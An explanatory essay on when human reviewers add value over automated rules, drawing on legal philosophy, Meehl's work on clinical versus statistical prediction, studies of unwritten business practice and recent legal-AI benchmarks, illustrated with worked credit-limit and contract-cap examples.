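# Human-in-the-loop review: when human judgement adds value beyond automated rule-following

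## What is the difference between following a procedure and judging a case?

Human-in-the-loop review lets a person approve, change or reject an automated output before it takes effect. Banks use it for loan applications that a scoring model has graded, manufacturers for sales forecasts, and legal departments for contracts that software has marked up. The term is also used in flight simulation and in the debate over autonomous weapons, but the subject here is the review of decisions about particular cases. Whether review improves those decisions depends a good deal on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who repeats the system's steps can catch a slip and little else, while one who brings in a fact or a purpose that the system lacked can change the answer, for better or worse.

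A procedure is a set of steps, fixed in advance, for reaching a decision from stated inputs. Contextual judgement means deciding a case using facts, purposes or trade-offs that the procedure does not state. The distinction does not depend on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A clerk working down a checklist follows a procedure just as a computer does.

In an invented example, a supplier of electrical parts sells on credit to a distributor, which may owe it up to £200,000 at any time. The distributor asks to raise the limit to £300,000. The supplier's system rejects the request because company policy bars an increase for any customer with two late payments in the past year, and the ledger shows two. The account manager, who speaks to the distributor every week, knows that it paid late because it disputed both invoices, and that it has won a large contract it has not yet announced.

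The record is all the information the automated system receives about a case, which here means the ledger, the past orders and the distributor's published accounts. Private information is anything the reviewer knows that is not in the record, such as the new contract. If the manager raises the limit anyway, her decision to depart from the automated output is an override. Discretion is the authority to make that decision. A person can have private information without discretion, or discretion without private information. An account manager may know about the contract but only be able to appeal to head office, while a reviewer at head office may have full power to override but see only the data the system has already used.

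Firms place the reviewer at different points. In the fullest form, a person reviews every output and must approve it before it takes effect. Under review by exception, the system decides most cases alone and refers only those that meet some test, such as a sum above a threshold. A firm can also let all decisions take effect and have an auditor examine a sample weeks later. This is too late for most of the customers affected, but it can expose a rule that repeatedly goes wrong. Or the firm can review only the decisions that people appeal, which means it never reviews the case of a distributor that switches to another supplier without appealing. Sampling and appeals fall outside the strict definition of human-in-the-loop review because the decision has already taken effect, but a firm may rely on them for part of the same work.

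### Why a rule fixed in advance misfires

A household may ban shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes then breaks the rule without leaving a mark, while a guest with very dirty bare feet follows it and soils the floor. Lawyers would call this rule overinclusive because it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive because it misses cases within it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) takes the example from experiments on how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. Participants based their answers on both the rule's letter and its spirit.

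Even a carefully written law will be wrong in some cases, as Aristotle explained in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. All law is universal, he wrote, but on some matters no universal statement is correct, so lawmakers write what is usually right and accept some error. He attributed this error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. His remedy, which he called equity, is to correct the law by saying what the lawmaker would have said if present and aware of the case. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. Because a judge applying equity completes the lawmaker's intention rather than deciding as they please, equity doesn't cover an account manager who ignores credit policy because the distributor's owner is her friend.

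The standard modern example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled cases, or people could not use it to communicate, and that around the core lies a penumbra of cases where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Deduction alone cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because someone must first supply the premise that roller skates, for example, are or are not vehicles for the purpose of this rule. On Hart's account, some idea of what the rule ought to be makes one such choice better than another. Lawyers often call this freedom to choose "discretion" too, which is a wider use of the word than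 the authority to override.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that a rule could be hard to apply even in its core cases. Suppose some residents want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller denied that anyone could say whether the rule bars it without asking what the rule is for. Frederick Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller could largely accept the idea of a penumbra but rejected the idea that language alone fixes a core. Fuller's other example shows a rule misfiring in both directions. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train dozes off, sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow,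 but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the statute makes only the passenger guilty.

This dispute matters to anyone designing a review. If only borderline words cause trouble, a firm can identify the hard cases by their wording and send them to a person. But if a case can look clear and still come out wrong, the firm can't identify it that way. The distributor's refusal is the kind of case Fuller described, because there is nothing vague about two late payments.

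In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that a longer rule could not avoid all this because lawmakers have two handicaps. The first is relative ignorance of fact, since no lawmaker can foresee every combination of circumstances. This leads to the second, relative indeterminacy of aim. People who ban vehicles for the sake of quiet have decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they never thought of the toy car. Whoever rules on it later has to choose between the interests, and the choice makes the aim more definite. Aristotle's judge can look for the answer that the lawmaker would have given, but on Hart's view there may be no such answer.

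Hart argued that rules work well where few circumstances would change anyone's view of a case. Killing is an example, since its exceptions are few and easy to name. Rules also work where having a clear rule matters more than which rule it is, as with the side of the road on which people drive. Where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule, the law can set a standard such as "reasonable care" and let a court decide afterwards what it required.

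### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers call a command such as "take reasonable care" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what someone has done. Rules therefore tend to take more work to create, and standards tend to take more work to use, both for the people who must work out what to do and for the adjudicator. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can easily find out how the rule applies to them. For example, a distributor that knows about the late-payment policy can make sure to pay on time.

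Suppose the supplier spends £30,000 writing and programming a credit rule that costs £1 a case to apply, while a manager's examination costs £40 a case. The rule saves £39 a case and pays for itself after about 770 cases. If it gets two cases in a hundred wrong that a manager would have got right, at an average loss of £1,000, these errors cost £20 per case decided. The saving drops to £19, and the break-even point rises to about 1,580 cases. At four errors in a hundred, the cost is £40 per case, which exceeds the £39 saving, so the rule never pays for itself at any volume. These calculations make the large assumption that managers make no mistakes the rule would have avoided.

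A rule's misfire is also a weaker argument for discretion than it may seem. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a command distinguishes cases from when its content is decided. A supplier whose rule penalises customers for honest disputes can keep the rule and refine it so that it counts only two late payments on undisputed invoices. Such redrafting can handle any exception that someone has thought of and that the record can show, but not a case nobody foresaw or a fact nobody wrote down.

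### Three kinds of automation

Most of the argument about rigid rules dates from a time when automation meant software that applies written rules. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Benjamin Recht (2025) calls these "mechanical rules", meaning well-defined steps that turn data into a decision. His example is a tax credit that depends on hard thresholds for a person's income and expenses. The supplier's late-payment policy works the same way. Software that applies such a rule gets a case wrong whenever the rule does, and may make further errors if the programmer misread the policy.

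Statistical models predict from past cases. Recht, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, calls them actuarial rules, which are mechanical rules that decide by how often something happened in the past. The builders of a credit model estimate how often earlier customers with records like the distributor's failed to pay, and use that rate as the distributor's risk. The supplier then refuses credit if the risk is above some cut-off, instead of applying a clause about two late payments. This leaves no wording to misread, but the model gives the same score to every customer with the same record. If the ledger shows only dates, the model cannot distinguish a distributor that withheld payment over damaged goods from one that ran out of cash.

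Language models, the systems behind chatbots, accept instructions in ordinary prose. The supplier could tell one to refuse an increase "where the customer seems unlikely to pay" and give it the correspondence about the damaged goods. That instruction is a standard, and the model would apply it case by case, so automated decisions no longer have to follow rigid rules. The model would also do this cheaply, contrary to the usual assumption that standards cost more to apply than rules.

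The evidence on how well models apply vague words is mixed but fairly favourable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers differed statistically from the human ones but often fell within their range. They also leaned towards government and corporations, and were closer to the views of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. A supplier that lets a model decide what is "reasonable" may bring those leanings into its decisions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that eight models matched the direction of human judgements but were poor at matching their exact strength. For instance, the models gave social norms more weight than economics in judging what is reasonable, as people do. In one of its studies, the models' ratings of consent clustered in the middle of the scale. When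 a decision depends on a cut-off, such as a credit limit, an error of strength can matter as much as an error of direction.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that applying words such as "fair" and "unconscionable" requires social norms, ethics and common sense that nobody has codified. On its account, better document search does not help, because no reference material covers every context, and neither does splitting the task into steps, because the words do not break down into well-defined factors. This is a good argument that nobody can replace such standards with a procedure. It is a weaker argument about what language models can do, since they learn from huge quantities of ordinary writing in which people apply such words all the time.

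*JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether models' legal judgements err by applying rules too rigidly or by using discretion without grounds. Answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, were closest to the reference judgement in 90.6% of cases, and the rest split almost evenly between the two faults. For Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, the figure was 34.4%, with 45.3% of answers on the ungrounded side and 20.3% on the rigid side. A reviewer who expected Gemma to be too literal would be looking for the less common fault. However, these tests give the model each case in writing. In the supplier's office, it would still have no way of knowing about a contract that appears in none of its documents.

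### Five things a reviewer may do

The account manager can contribute to the distributor's case in five ways, which we can distinguish by varying what the policy states and what the record contains.

1. She may catch a misapplied rule. Suppose the written policy excludes disputed invoices and the distributor's complaints are on file, but the software compares only due dates with payment dates. Anyone who read the policy and the file with care could put this right, without ever having met the customer.

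2. She may supply a missing fact. Suppose the distributor complained by telephone and nobody logged the calls. The software then applied the policy correctly to an incomplete record, and once the manager adds the dispute the same policy gives the opposite answer.

3. She may see that the rule defeats its purpose here. Let the policy count every late payment, disputed or not, and let the record be complete. By its words the refusal is now correct. But the policy exists to keep credit from customers who cannot or will not pay what they owe, and a distributor that withheld money for damaged goods has shown neither failing. This is Aristotle's correction, made on behalf of whoever wrote the policy.

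4. She may choose between aims that the rule does not rank. The new contract will bring the supplier larger orders. It may also leave the distributor owing more, and for longer, if its own customer pays slowly. The supplier wants to sell more and wants to limit its loss if any one customer fails, and the policy does not state how much of one it would give up for the other. The manager's position is that of the official facing Hart's toy car.

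5. She may answer for the decision. She signs it, gives the distributor reasons, and takes the blame if the debt goes bad.

A reviewer can change the credit limit by catching a misapplied rule, supplying a fact, seeing that the rule would defeat its own purpose, or choosing between aims. The reviewer can also take responsibility for the decision, which doesn't change the limit. Hart meant this kind of responsibility when he wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether a rule's words cover a case. Some laws require a human reviewer partly so that someone is responsible, whether or not the reviewer makes the decisions more accurate.

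In practice the contributions overlap. The contract is private information, perhaps told to the manager in confidence, so she has to disclose it before anyone can weigh extra sales against extra exposure. Knowing which contribution a case needs also helps show what could replace the reviewer. Better programming would fix the misapplied rule, and a new field in the customer file would capture the unlogged dispute. A language model given the policy's purpose and the correspondence might well notice that the refusal served no purpose. The choice between sales and exposure is harder to automate, because the supplier would first have to decide how to balance the two.

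*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), offers another list. It groups three kinds of correction (error, situational and bias) under one heading, and adds roles for resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. The first two kinds of correction correspond roughly to the contributions that can change the distributor's limit. Bias often shows only across many cases, so an auditor with a sample is better placed to find it than a manager with a single file. Dignity, the respect owed to the person whose case is being decided, matters more for a prisoner seeking parole than for a company seeking credit.

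Reuben Binns (2022) makes a stronger claim for the human reviewer in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Statistical models cannot assess cases this way because they generalise from earlier ones, and it is unclear whether people can either. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who answered a similar objection to medical statistics in 1952 by pointing out that clinicians also choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three patients or in twenty. The account manager's trust in the distributor likewise rests partly on other customers who disputed invoices and then paid. Binns also notes that human judgement may be applied unevenly. Two distributors with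 identical records can get different limits because one's account manager calls every week and the other's does not.

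## Why does some commercial information stay unwritten, and what does it change in a contract review?

The account manager learned about the distributor's new contract on the telephone and entered none of what she heard in the ledger. Whether requiring her to write it down would work depends on why she hadn't, and people leave commercial facts out of the record for several unrelated reasons. Better data capture, such as a new field in the customer file or automatic call transcripts, removes only some of these reasons.

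### Why people leave facts out

People can't put everything they know into words. An experienced buyer may be able to tell from a sales representative's manner that a "final" price is not final, without being able to name the sign. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was a face, which we can pick out among thousands though we usually can't explain how. He also described how the police drew out some of this knowledge by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A firm that asks its buyers good questions may likewise learn more than it would from a blank comment box, but it wouldn't learn everything, just as witnesses still can't explain how they match a remembered nose to a picture.

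Much knowledge that seems tacit could be written down but hasn't been. A lawyer's markup of a contract shows what she changed but often not why it mattered. micro1 makes this point in its account of RedlineBench, a 2026 test of AI contract negotiation that it built with another company, Crosby. When asked, though, the lawyers who helped build the test wrote down criteria for their most important decisions as they went along.

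Explaining takes time, though. An account manager with 80 customers who spent five minutes a week writing notes on each would use 400 minutes a week, nearly a working day, and few of the notes would ever affect a decision. Better data capture helps most with this problem. Software that transcribes and summarises her calls reduces the time needed to very little, provided that customers speak as freely when they are recorded.

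A company may also keep a fact unwritten on purpose. The distributor may have told the manager about its contract in confidence. A buyer may not want to put in writing that it has no other source for a part, because someone could forward the document to the supplier, or a court could order the company to hand it over in a lawsuit. Making data capture more convenient doesn't solve this, since these people could already write the fact down and chose not to. Limiting who can read the record guards against leaks but helps less against a court order.

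Other facts are too new to have been recorded. If a fire closes a supplier's factory at eight in the morning, the purchasing manager may hear of it by nine, while the supplier database still shows normal deliveries at noon. Live data shortens this delay, but some delay will remain wherever a person is the first to hear the news.

The hardest facts to record in advance are those nobody expected to matter. Database designers can't foresee every case, just as Hart's lawmakers couldn't. After one bad refusal, the supplier can add a column to its ledger for why a customer paid late. Keeping every email and transcript covers more cases, because a language model could find a stray remark about damaged goods that may turn out to matter, but only if somebody made the remark.

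A fact can stay unwritten for more than one of these reasons. The distributor's contract was both recent and confidential, so logging calls faster might not have put it in the ledger.

### How much firms leave out of their contracts

Firms write contracts to settle things in advance. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, the American law professor Stewart Macaulay (1963) examined how far manufacturers did so. He interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, for between half an hour and six hours each. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, 17 made machinery, and none made food or textiles. Macaulay called his results preliminary and warned that the choice of companies might have biased them considerably.

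He listed four matters that the parties to a deal can plan: what each will do, what happens if circumstances change, what happens if someone fails to perform, and whether a court could enforce the deal. On each matter they may agree explicitly, share an unspoken understanding, hold conflicting unspoken assumptions, or never think about it at all. In his example, a buyer orders ten cars to use as taxis. Both sides may assume that the buyer can cancel if the taxi business collapses, though neither has mentioned it. If a car breaks down, the seller may assume that it owes only a repair, while the buyer also expects compensation for lost fares. A reviewer who has only the document can't tell a shared understanding from a hidden disagreement, because neither is written down.

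Macaulay found that businesspeople usually settled what they were selling and for how much, and often little else. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed said the fine print on their orders frequently conflicted with that on the supplier's reply. One large packaging manufacturer checked its orders from five days in four different years. Depending on the year, 59.5% to 75% of the orders had produced no agreement on terms or no contract at all.

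People also departed from terms they did have. A buyer who cancelled an order breached the contract and owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept cancellations. When a dispute arose, the two sides often negotiated by telephone as though they had never signed a detailed agreement.

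Part of his explanation was that arguing over remote possibilities takes time and can lose the sale. Some businesspeople also left terms vague because a precise contract would bind them to its exact terms too, and they preferred to negotiate once they knew the actual circumstances. They could do this because they had other ways of making people perform. A salesperson and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and a seller who let a customer down risked losing repeat orders and its reputation in the trade.

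The choice of reviewer also mattered. Sales departments saw contract terms as another obstacle to a sale, while finance departments wanted them as a means of control. A company's own lawyer sometimes had to arbitrate, and so made a business decision that was presented as legal advice. Some businesspeople sent an agreement to the lawyer only to gain time while they looked for a better deal, so software that returned the draft in a minute would not help them.

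This evidence is more than sixty years old, and even then large companies planned important deals carefully. The contract for the sale of the Empire State Building ran to 400 pages. In an incomplete draft based on later interviews, Bozovic and Hadfield describe companies that tailored their contracts at the outset, consulted them when problems arose and often amended them. Bozovic and Hadfield had a small sample and called their findings suggestive. If the pattern is general, firms now write down more of their relationships than the firms Macaulay studied, so a reviewer would have less knowledge that isn't already in writing.

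### When unwritten practice changes what a contract means

Unwritten facts can affect a contract review in two ways. They can change whether a term is worth accepting, and they can change what the term means. American commercial law provides for changes of meaning in section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact with their own variations. New York's version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), recognises practice of three kinds:

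- Course of performance is repeated conduct under the contract in question, which the other party knew about, could have objected to, and accepted.
- Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions, where this fairly establishes a common understanding.
- Usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or trade that people are justified in expecting it.

Any of these may give a term a particular meaning, and may supplement or qualify the agreement. Suppose a supplier's draft promises "prompt" replacement of faulty parts, and under ten earlier contracts the supplier always replaced them within 48 hours. A court could use that history to decide what "prompt" means. A lawyer who knows the history might accept the word as written, but an AI reviewer with only the draft would probably ask for a deadline.

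The history carries less weight against a clear term. Under the section, courts must read the words and the practice as consistent where reasonable, and otherwise prefer the express terms. If the draft allows the supplier 30 days to replace a part, the buyer can't rely on the 48-hour habit to shorten them. Among the unwritten practices, course of performance outranks course of dealing, which outranks usage of trade. Conduct under the contract itself may also help show that a party has waived or modified a clear term. Anyone who relies on a trade usage has to prove it as a fact and give the other side fair notice. Knowledge of past dealings therefore helps most where the wording is vague, and a lawyer should be wary of accepting a clear but harsh term just because the supplier has always been generous.

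### One contract, from flag to signature

In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer in New York spends $400,000 a year on pressure sensors from one supplier. Its playbook is a written list of acceptable, negotiable and unacceptable contract terms. Under the playbook, a cap on the supplier's liability is acceptable at twice the annual price, negotiable down to the annual price, and unacceptable below that. The supplier's draft sets the cap at $100,000.

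Companies can already buy software for the first step. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, for example, advertises review of the other side's draft against a playbook, with tracked changes. Here the AI reviewer finds the clause, works out that the cap is a quarter of the annual price, flags it as unacceptable and proposes $800,000 instead, all without making a mistake.

The lawyer accepts the cap anyway. No other company makes a sensor that fits the pump. The manufacturer must sign before the quarter ends or lose its place in the supplier's production schedule. Last year, the supplier also agreed to wait 60 days for payment instead of 30, after the head of purchasing said on the phone that she would return the favour.

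These facts can outweigh the playbook. Suppose, as rough figures, that there is a 2% chance over the year of a sensor fault that costs the manufacturer $400,000, and no chance of any other loss above the cap. Raising the cap from $100,000 to $400,000 would be worth 2% of $300,000, or $6,000. If the supplier is as likely to refuse as to agree, asking is worth $3,000. But if asking also carries a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline, which would cost $60,000 in idle production, the expected cost of asking is $12,000, so the lawyer is right to accept the $100,000 cap.

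If a second supplier were ready to step in, missing the deadline would cost almost nothing, and the lawyer should ask for the higher cap. She should also ask for it if the chance of a fault were 10%, because asking would then be worth $15,000. An engineer might know the chance of a fault when the lawyer does not. The lawyer's private information improves the decision only if she hasn't missed something more important.

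The manufacturer could give the AI reviewer some of what she knows:

1. **There is no other source.** The purchasing system may already list only one approved supplier, though it may not show that engineers tested two alternatives and rejected them. Adding this would be easy. The company would hesitate to state its dependence so plainly, because a supplier that learned of it could raise its price. The hesitation makes less sense if the supplier already knows. Macaulay noted that even General Motors might need a particular supplier for a time, and that a small supplier gains power over a large customer once production of an essential part has begun.

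2. **The deal must close this quarter.** This is a date, which someone could enter in a few seconds. It may be missing only because the production schedule changed two days ago. The company would again not want the supplier to see it, since a supplier that knows about the deadline can afford to wait. The date also needs checking. People who want a deal signed have a reason to call every deadline final, and the lawyer can telephone the factory to ask what would happen if signature slipped by a week.

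3. **The company owes a concession.** The head of purchasing remembers the favour, but nobody fixed its size. That is convenient for the manufacturer, which can repay with whatever costs it least. An entry that put a value on the favour would make the repayment less flexible and would strengthen the supplier's claim if it ever saw the entry. This is much the same reason that Macaulay's businesspeople had for leaving their obligations vague. The cap will settle the debt only if someone tells the supplier that this is the favour returned.

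Software companies have begun to supply such facts to their systems. Ivo, which sells contract-review software, says its Review 2.0 uses deal context and negotiation history in every clause recommendation. Richard Mabey, who runs the contract-software company Juro, argues in *Where does AI already beat lawyers* that the context AI lacks is just data it doesn't have yet. That is plausible for the sole source and the deadline, but less so for the favour, because the manufacturer may not want it recorded in any system.

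If the lawyer then files the signed contract with no explanation beyond "business decision", anyone who later trains a system on the company's contracts will find that the company sometimes accepts low caps, but not when or why.

### How lawyers and AI compare on contract work

Published comparisons of lawyers and AI mostly leave such facts out. A test can measure contextual judgement about a deal only if the people and systems taking it know something about the deal. Otherwise it measures how well they apply a standard that someone else has set.

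Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025, included 20 questions on redlining, the marking of changes on a draft contract. Law firms supplied the questions. Some asked for an amendment to make a clause meet a given standard, and others asked for an explanation of changes already marked in a contract. A language model graded the answers on 69 pass-or-fail checks, and Vals AI then reviewed the failures. The lawyers passed 55 checks (79.7%), and a tool called Vincent AI passed 37 (53.6%). For another tool, Harvey Assistant, the report gives 65.0% in its results table and 59.4% in its text. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals 41 passes out of 69 and no whole number of passes gives 65.0%.

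Both tools did well when the question set out a clause and a standard text in plain words. They did worse when they had to balance several requirements in one clause, and often just inserted the standard text. They also had trouble telling new wording from old in a marked-up document. Vals AI tested the products' general assistants, not their dedicated redlining features, and this may have lowered their results.

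The lawyers worked from the same instructions and context as the tools. They didn't know they were in a study, and nobody gave them a client's history or bargaining position. Vals AI suggests that their answers may have been brief because they lacked the audience, purpose and risk profile a lawyer would ordinarily have. Their lead of about 20 points over Harvey therefore reflects how well they executed playbooks and read marked-up documents. The tools were products of early 2025, so the lead is weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

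AI has done better at drafting. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test in which LegalBenchmarks.ai gave lawyers and 13 AI tools 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer scored 70% and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%, a difference of one draft if both attempted all 30. HumanSignal, whose software the graders used, says that language models graded the clear cases and people graded the difficult ones. It also says that legal AI tools raised material risks the lawyers had missed. But the result has little bearing on the liability cap, because a first draft can be reliable even if nobody has decided what to concede.

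Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) reports a study in which Ivo nearly matched a human lawyer at contract review. The lawyer scored 4.56 out of ten, Ivo 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Three senior lawyers assessed the work, and the lawyer they scored was a special counsel at a leading American firm. Ivo calls the study independent, although it ran the study itself and its own product took part. One lawyer is also a weak basis for comparing the tools with the profession, and the headline scores don't show how much any of the three knew about the deal.

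Independent evidence is scarce. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out how little information exists on the performance and risks of widely marketed legal AI tools. *ContractEval* (2025) tests how well language models identify risks in individual clauses, but it compares the models with one another, so it can't show what a lawyer would add.

Newer tests do include a commercial setting. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark In-House Contracting*, from June 2026, adds 500 tasks on contract work done by in-house lawyers, including negotiations in which an AI agent must keep track of changing context. RedlineBench simulates three software deals between a young technology company and larger customers, each negotiated over four turns. A model receives its own side's playbook and a brief on the deal, but not the other side's playbook. Lawyers wrote the scoring criteria,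 about a third of which concern commercial instructions such as budget limits and launch dates. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

GPT-5.5 came first with a score of 50.5%. Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.1% and 44.4% respectively. micro1 concludes that the models remain well short of lawyers. The scores alone don't show this, because micro1 reports no score for a lawyer on the same criteria, and one good negotiator might fail many of another's criteria.

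All four models scored lowest in the opening turn (17.9% to 30.3%), when they had to decide for themselves which issues to raise. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered at that stage, so differences of taste are unlikely to explain the low scores. In later turns, the models met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's change, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting it. The gap was widest in a deal where the brief told the technology company that it had to win the contract. In one turn of that deal, Claude Opus 4.8 met 98% of the criteria for accepting changes and 6.6% of those for rejecting them.

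An AI reviewer told about the pump manufacturer's deadline might therefore accept the low cap, as the lawyer did, but also accept a clause that let the supplier raise its price at will. To find out whether such a system can weigh a deadline, a company should test it on terms that no deadline would justify.

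## When is a person right to overrule a formula?

The lawyer who accepted the low liability cap had facts that outweighed the playbook. Reviewers often believe they have such facts, and are sometimes wrong. In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a person should act on that belief. He used "formula" to mean a mechanical rule, such as a points score or a table of past rates. He was interested in predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole.

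### The broken leg and the patient Jones

Suppose a sociologist's formula gives a probability of 0.90 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the 0.90 and predict that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's sample may not have included one.

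Meehl picked out four features that make this override safe:

1. A broken leg is an objective fact, which anyone who takes the trouble can check.
2. Its effect is almost certain. Everyone's experience confirms that people who have just broken a leg don't move about much.
3. Nothing else about the professor is likely to cancel it out, not even a passion for the film that is showing.
4. Getting from the fact to the prediction takes only common experience, with no disputed theory in between.

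He contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones, to whom a formula gives a 0.75 chance of success in treatment. Jones's clinicians expect him to fail because of his personality. They have to infer his personality from what he says and does, so they may disagree about it. Even if they are right about it, they may not know how often such patients fail, or whether something else about Jones will offset it. Their prediction also depends on a theory of personality that other psychologists may reject.

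Meehl concluded that people should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very rarely. He accepted that people would mostly rely on their own judgement, because most questions had no formula.

The distributor's new contract falls between the two cases. The account manager can verify the contract by asking to see a copy, and a company with more work usually finds it easier to pay its bills. But the contract lacks the third feature, because that benefit could be cancelled out if the distributor's new customer pays slowly.

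Reviewers can easily convince themselves that a case like Jones's is a broken leg. Meehl proposed that clinicians record how confident they were when they disagreed with a formula, so that researchers could test whether their high-confidence overrides were more accurate than the formula. In a passage from his 1954 book that Recht quotes, Meehl had already argued that when a clinician says a patient is different, or that he feels surer this time, someone should count how often that clinician has been right when he felt that way. If the formula has done better in those cases, Meehl argued, the clinician's colleagues should ignore the feeling.

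### How often an override has to be right

If 1,000 patients have Jones's score, the formula predicts that all of them will succeed, and 750 do. Suppose clinicians overturn 100 of these predictions. If they choose the 100 at random, they turn about 75 correct predictions into errors and correct about 25 errors, so the number of correct predictions falls to about 700. If 60 of the 100 are true failures, they correct 60 errors and introduce 40, so the number rises to 770.

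| True failures among the 100 overturned | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 25 (random choice) | 700 |
| 40 | 730 |
| 50 | 750 |
| 60 | 770 |

Clinicians who overrule the formula to predict failure break even when 50 of every 100 patients they pick fail. Only a quarter of all the patients fail, so the clinicians must find a group that fails twice as often as usual. If 40 in 100 fail, the clinicians are better than chance at spotting failures, but they still make the predictions worse.

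Overruling a higher score also requires a stronger fact. At a score of 0.75, successes outnumber failures by three to one. A fact about Jones therefore justifies predicting failure only if, among patients with his score, it is more than three times as common in those who fail as in those who succeed. At 0.90 the odds are nine to one, so the fact must be more than nine times as common. A broken leg easily passes this test because hardly anyone who goes to the cinema has just broken a leg.

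The records Meehl wanted would need to cover many cases. A clinician who gets seven out of ten confident overrides right is above the break-even rate, but a clinician who only breaks even in the long run would do at least that well by chance about 17% of the time. Seventy right out of 100 would be very hard to attribute to luck.

### When one error costs more than the other

Counting correct predictions treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the supplier's formula approves credit for a distributor that a reviewer thinks has a 30% chance of defaulting. Refusing a distributor that would have paid loses £2,000 in profit, and lending to one that defaults loses £8,000. The reviewer should refuse credit, although the distributor will probably pay, because lending has an expected loss of £2,400 (30% of £8,000) and refusing has an expected loss of £1,400 (70% of £2,000).

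In general, an override is worthwhile when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the loss it would prevent (L), exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss it would cause (C). The chance of being right must therefore exceed C / (C + L), which is 50% when the two losses are equal and 20% in the supplier's case. If a mistaken refusal cost £6,000 and a correct one saved £2,000, the reviewer would have to be more than 75% sure.

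Unequal costs can also make a reviewer look more skilled than she is. In this example, a reviewer who refused 100 of the approved distributors at random would prevent about 25 defaults, saving £200,000, and lose 75 good customers, worth £150,000. She would appear to have earned the supplier £50,000. But refusing all 1,000 would have gained £500,000, because their average chance of default, 25%, is above the 20% break-even point. The supplier set its cut-off in the wrong place and can move it without employing a reviewer.

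*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examines how such rules compare with doctors' judgement, and attributes the differences mainly to the threshold each uses for diagnosing a disease. Whether the rule or the doctor is preferable then depends on how much good a correct diagnosis does and how much harm a false one does. Comparisons in medicine can also confuse a reviewer's knowledge with her choice of threshold, so a fair test of her knowledge has to separate the two.

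### What the comparisons found

Researchers began comparing people with formulas in the 1920s. Recht describes the earliest study that Meehl found, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each factor a 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

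Burgess also compared his formula with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the formula predicted would keep to their parole, 86% did, and of those it predicted would violate parole, 51% did. The first psychiatrist's forecasts were right 85% and 30% of the time, and the second's 80% and 51%. The formula therefore beat the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast by at most one percentage point, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. It also produced a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

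By 1957 Meehl had 27 studies that compared clinicians with statistical methods. The statistical method was clearly better in 17, about equal in ten, and worse in none. Later reviewers found some exceptions. William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons. According to Recht's summary, formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five points in 48%, and people were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

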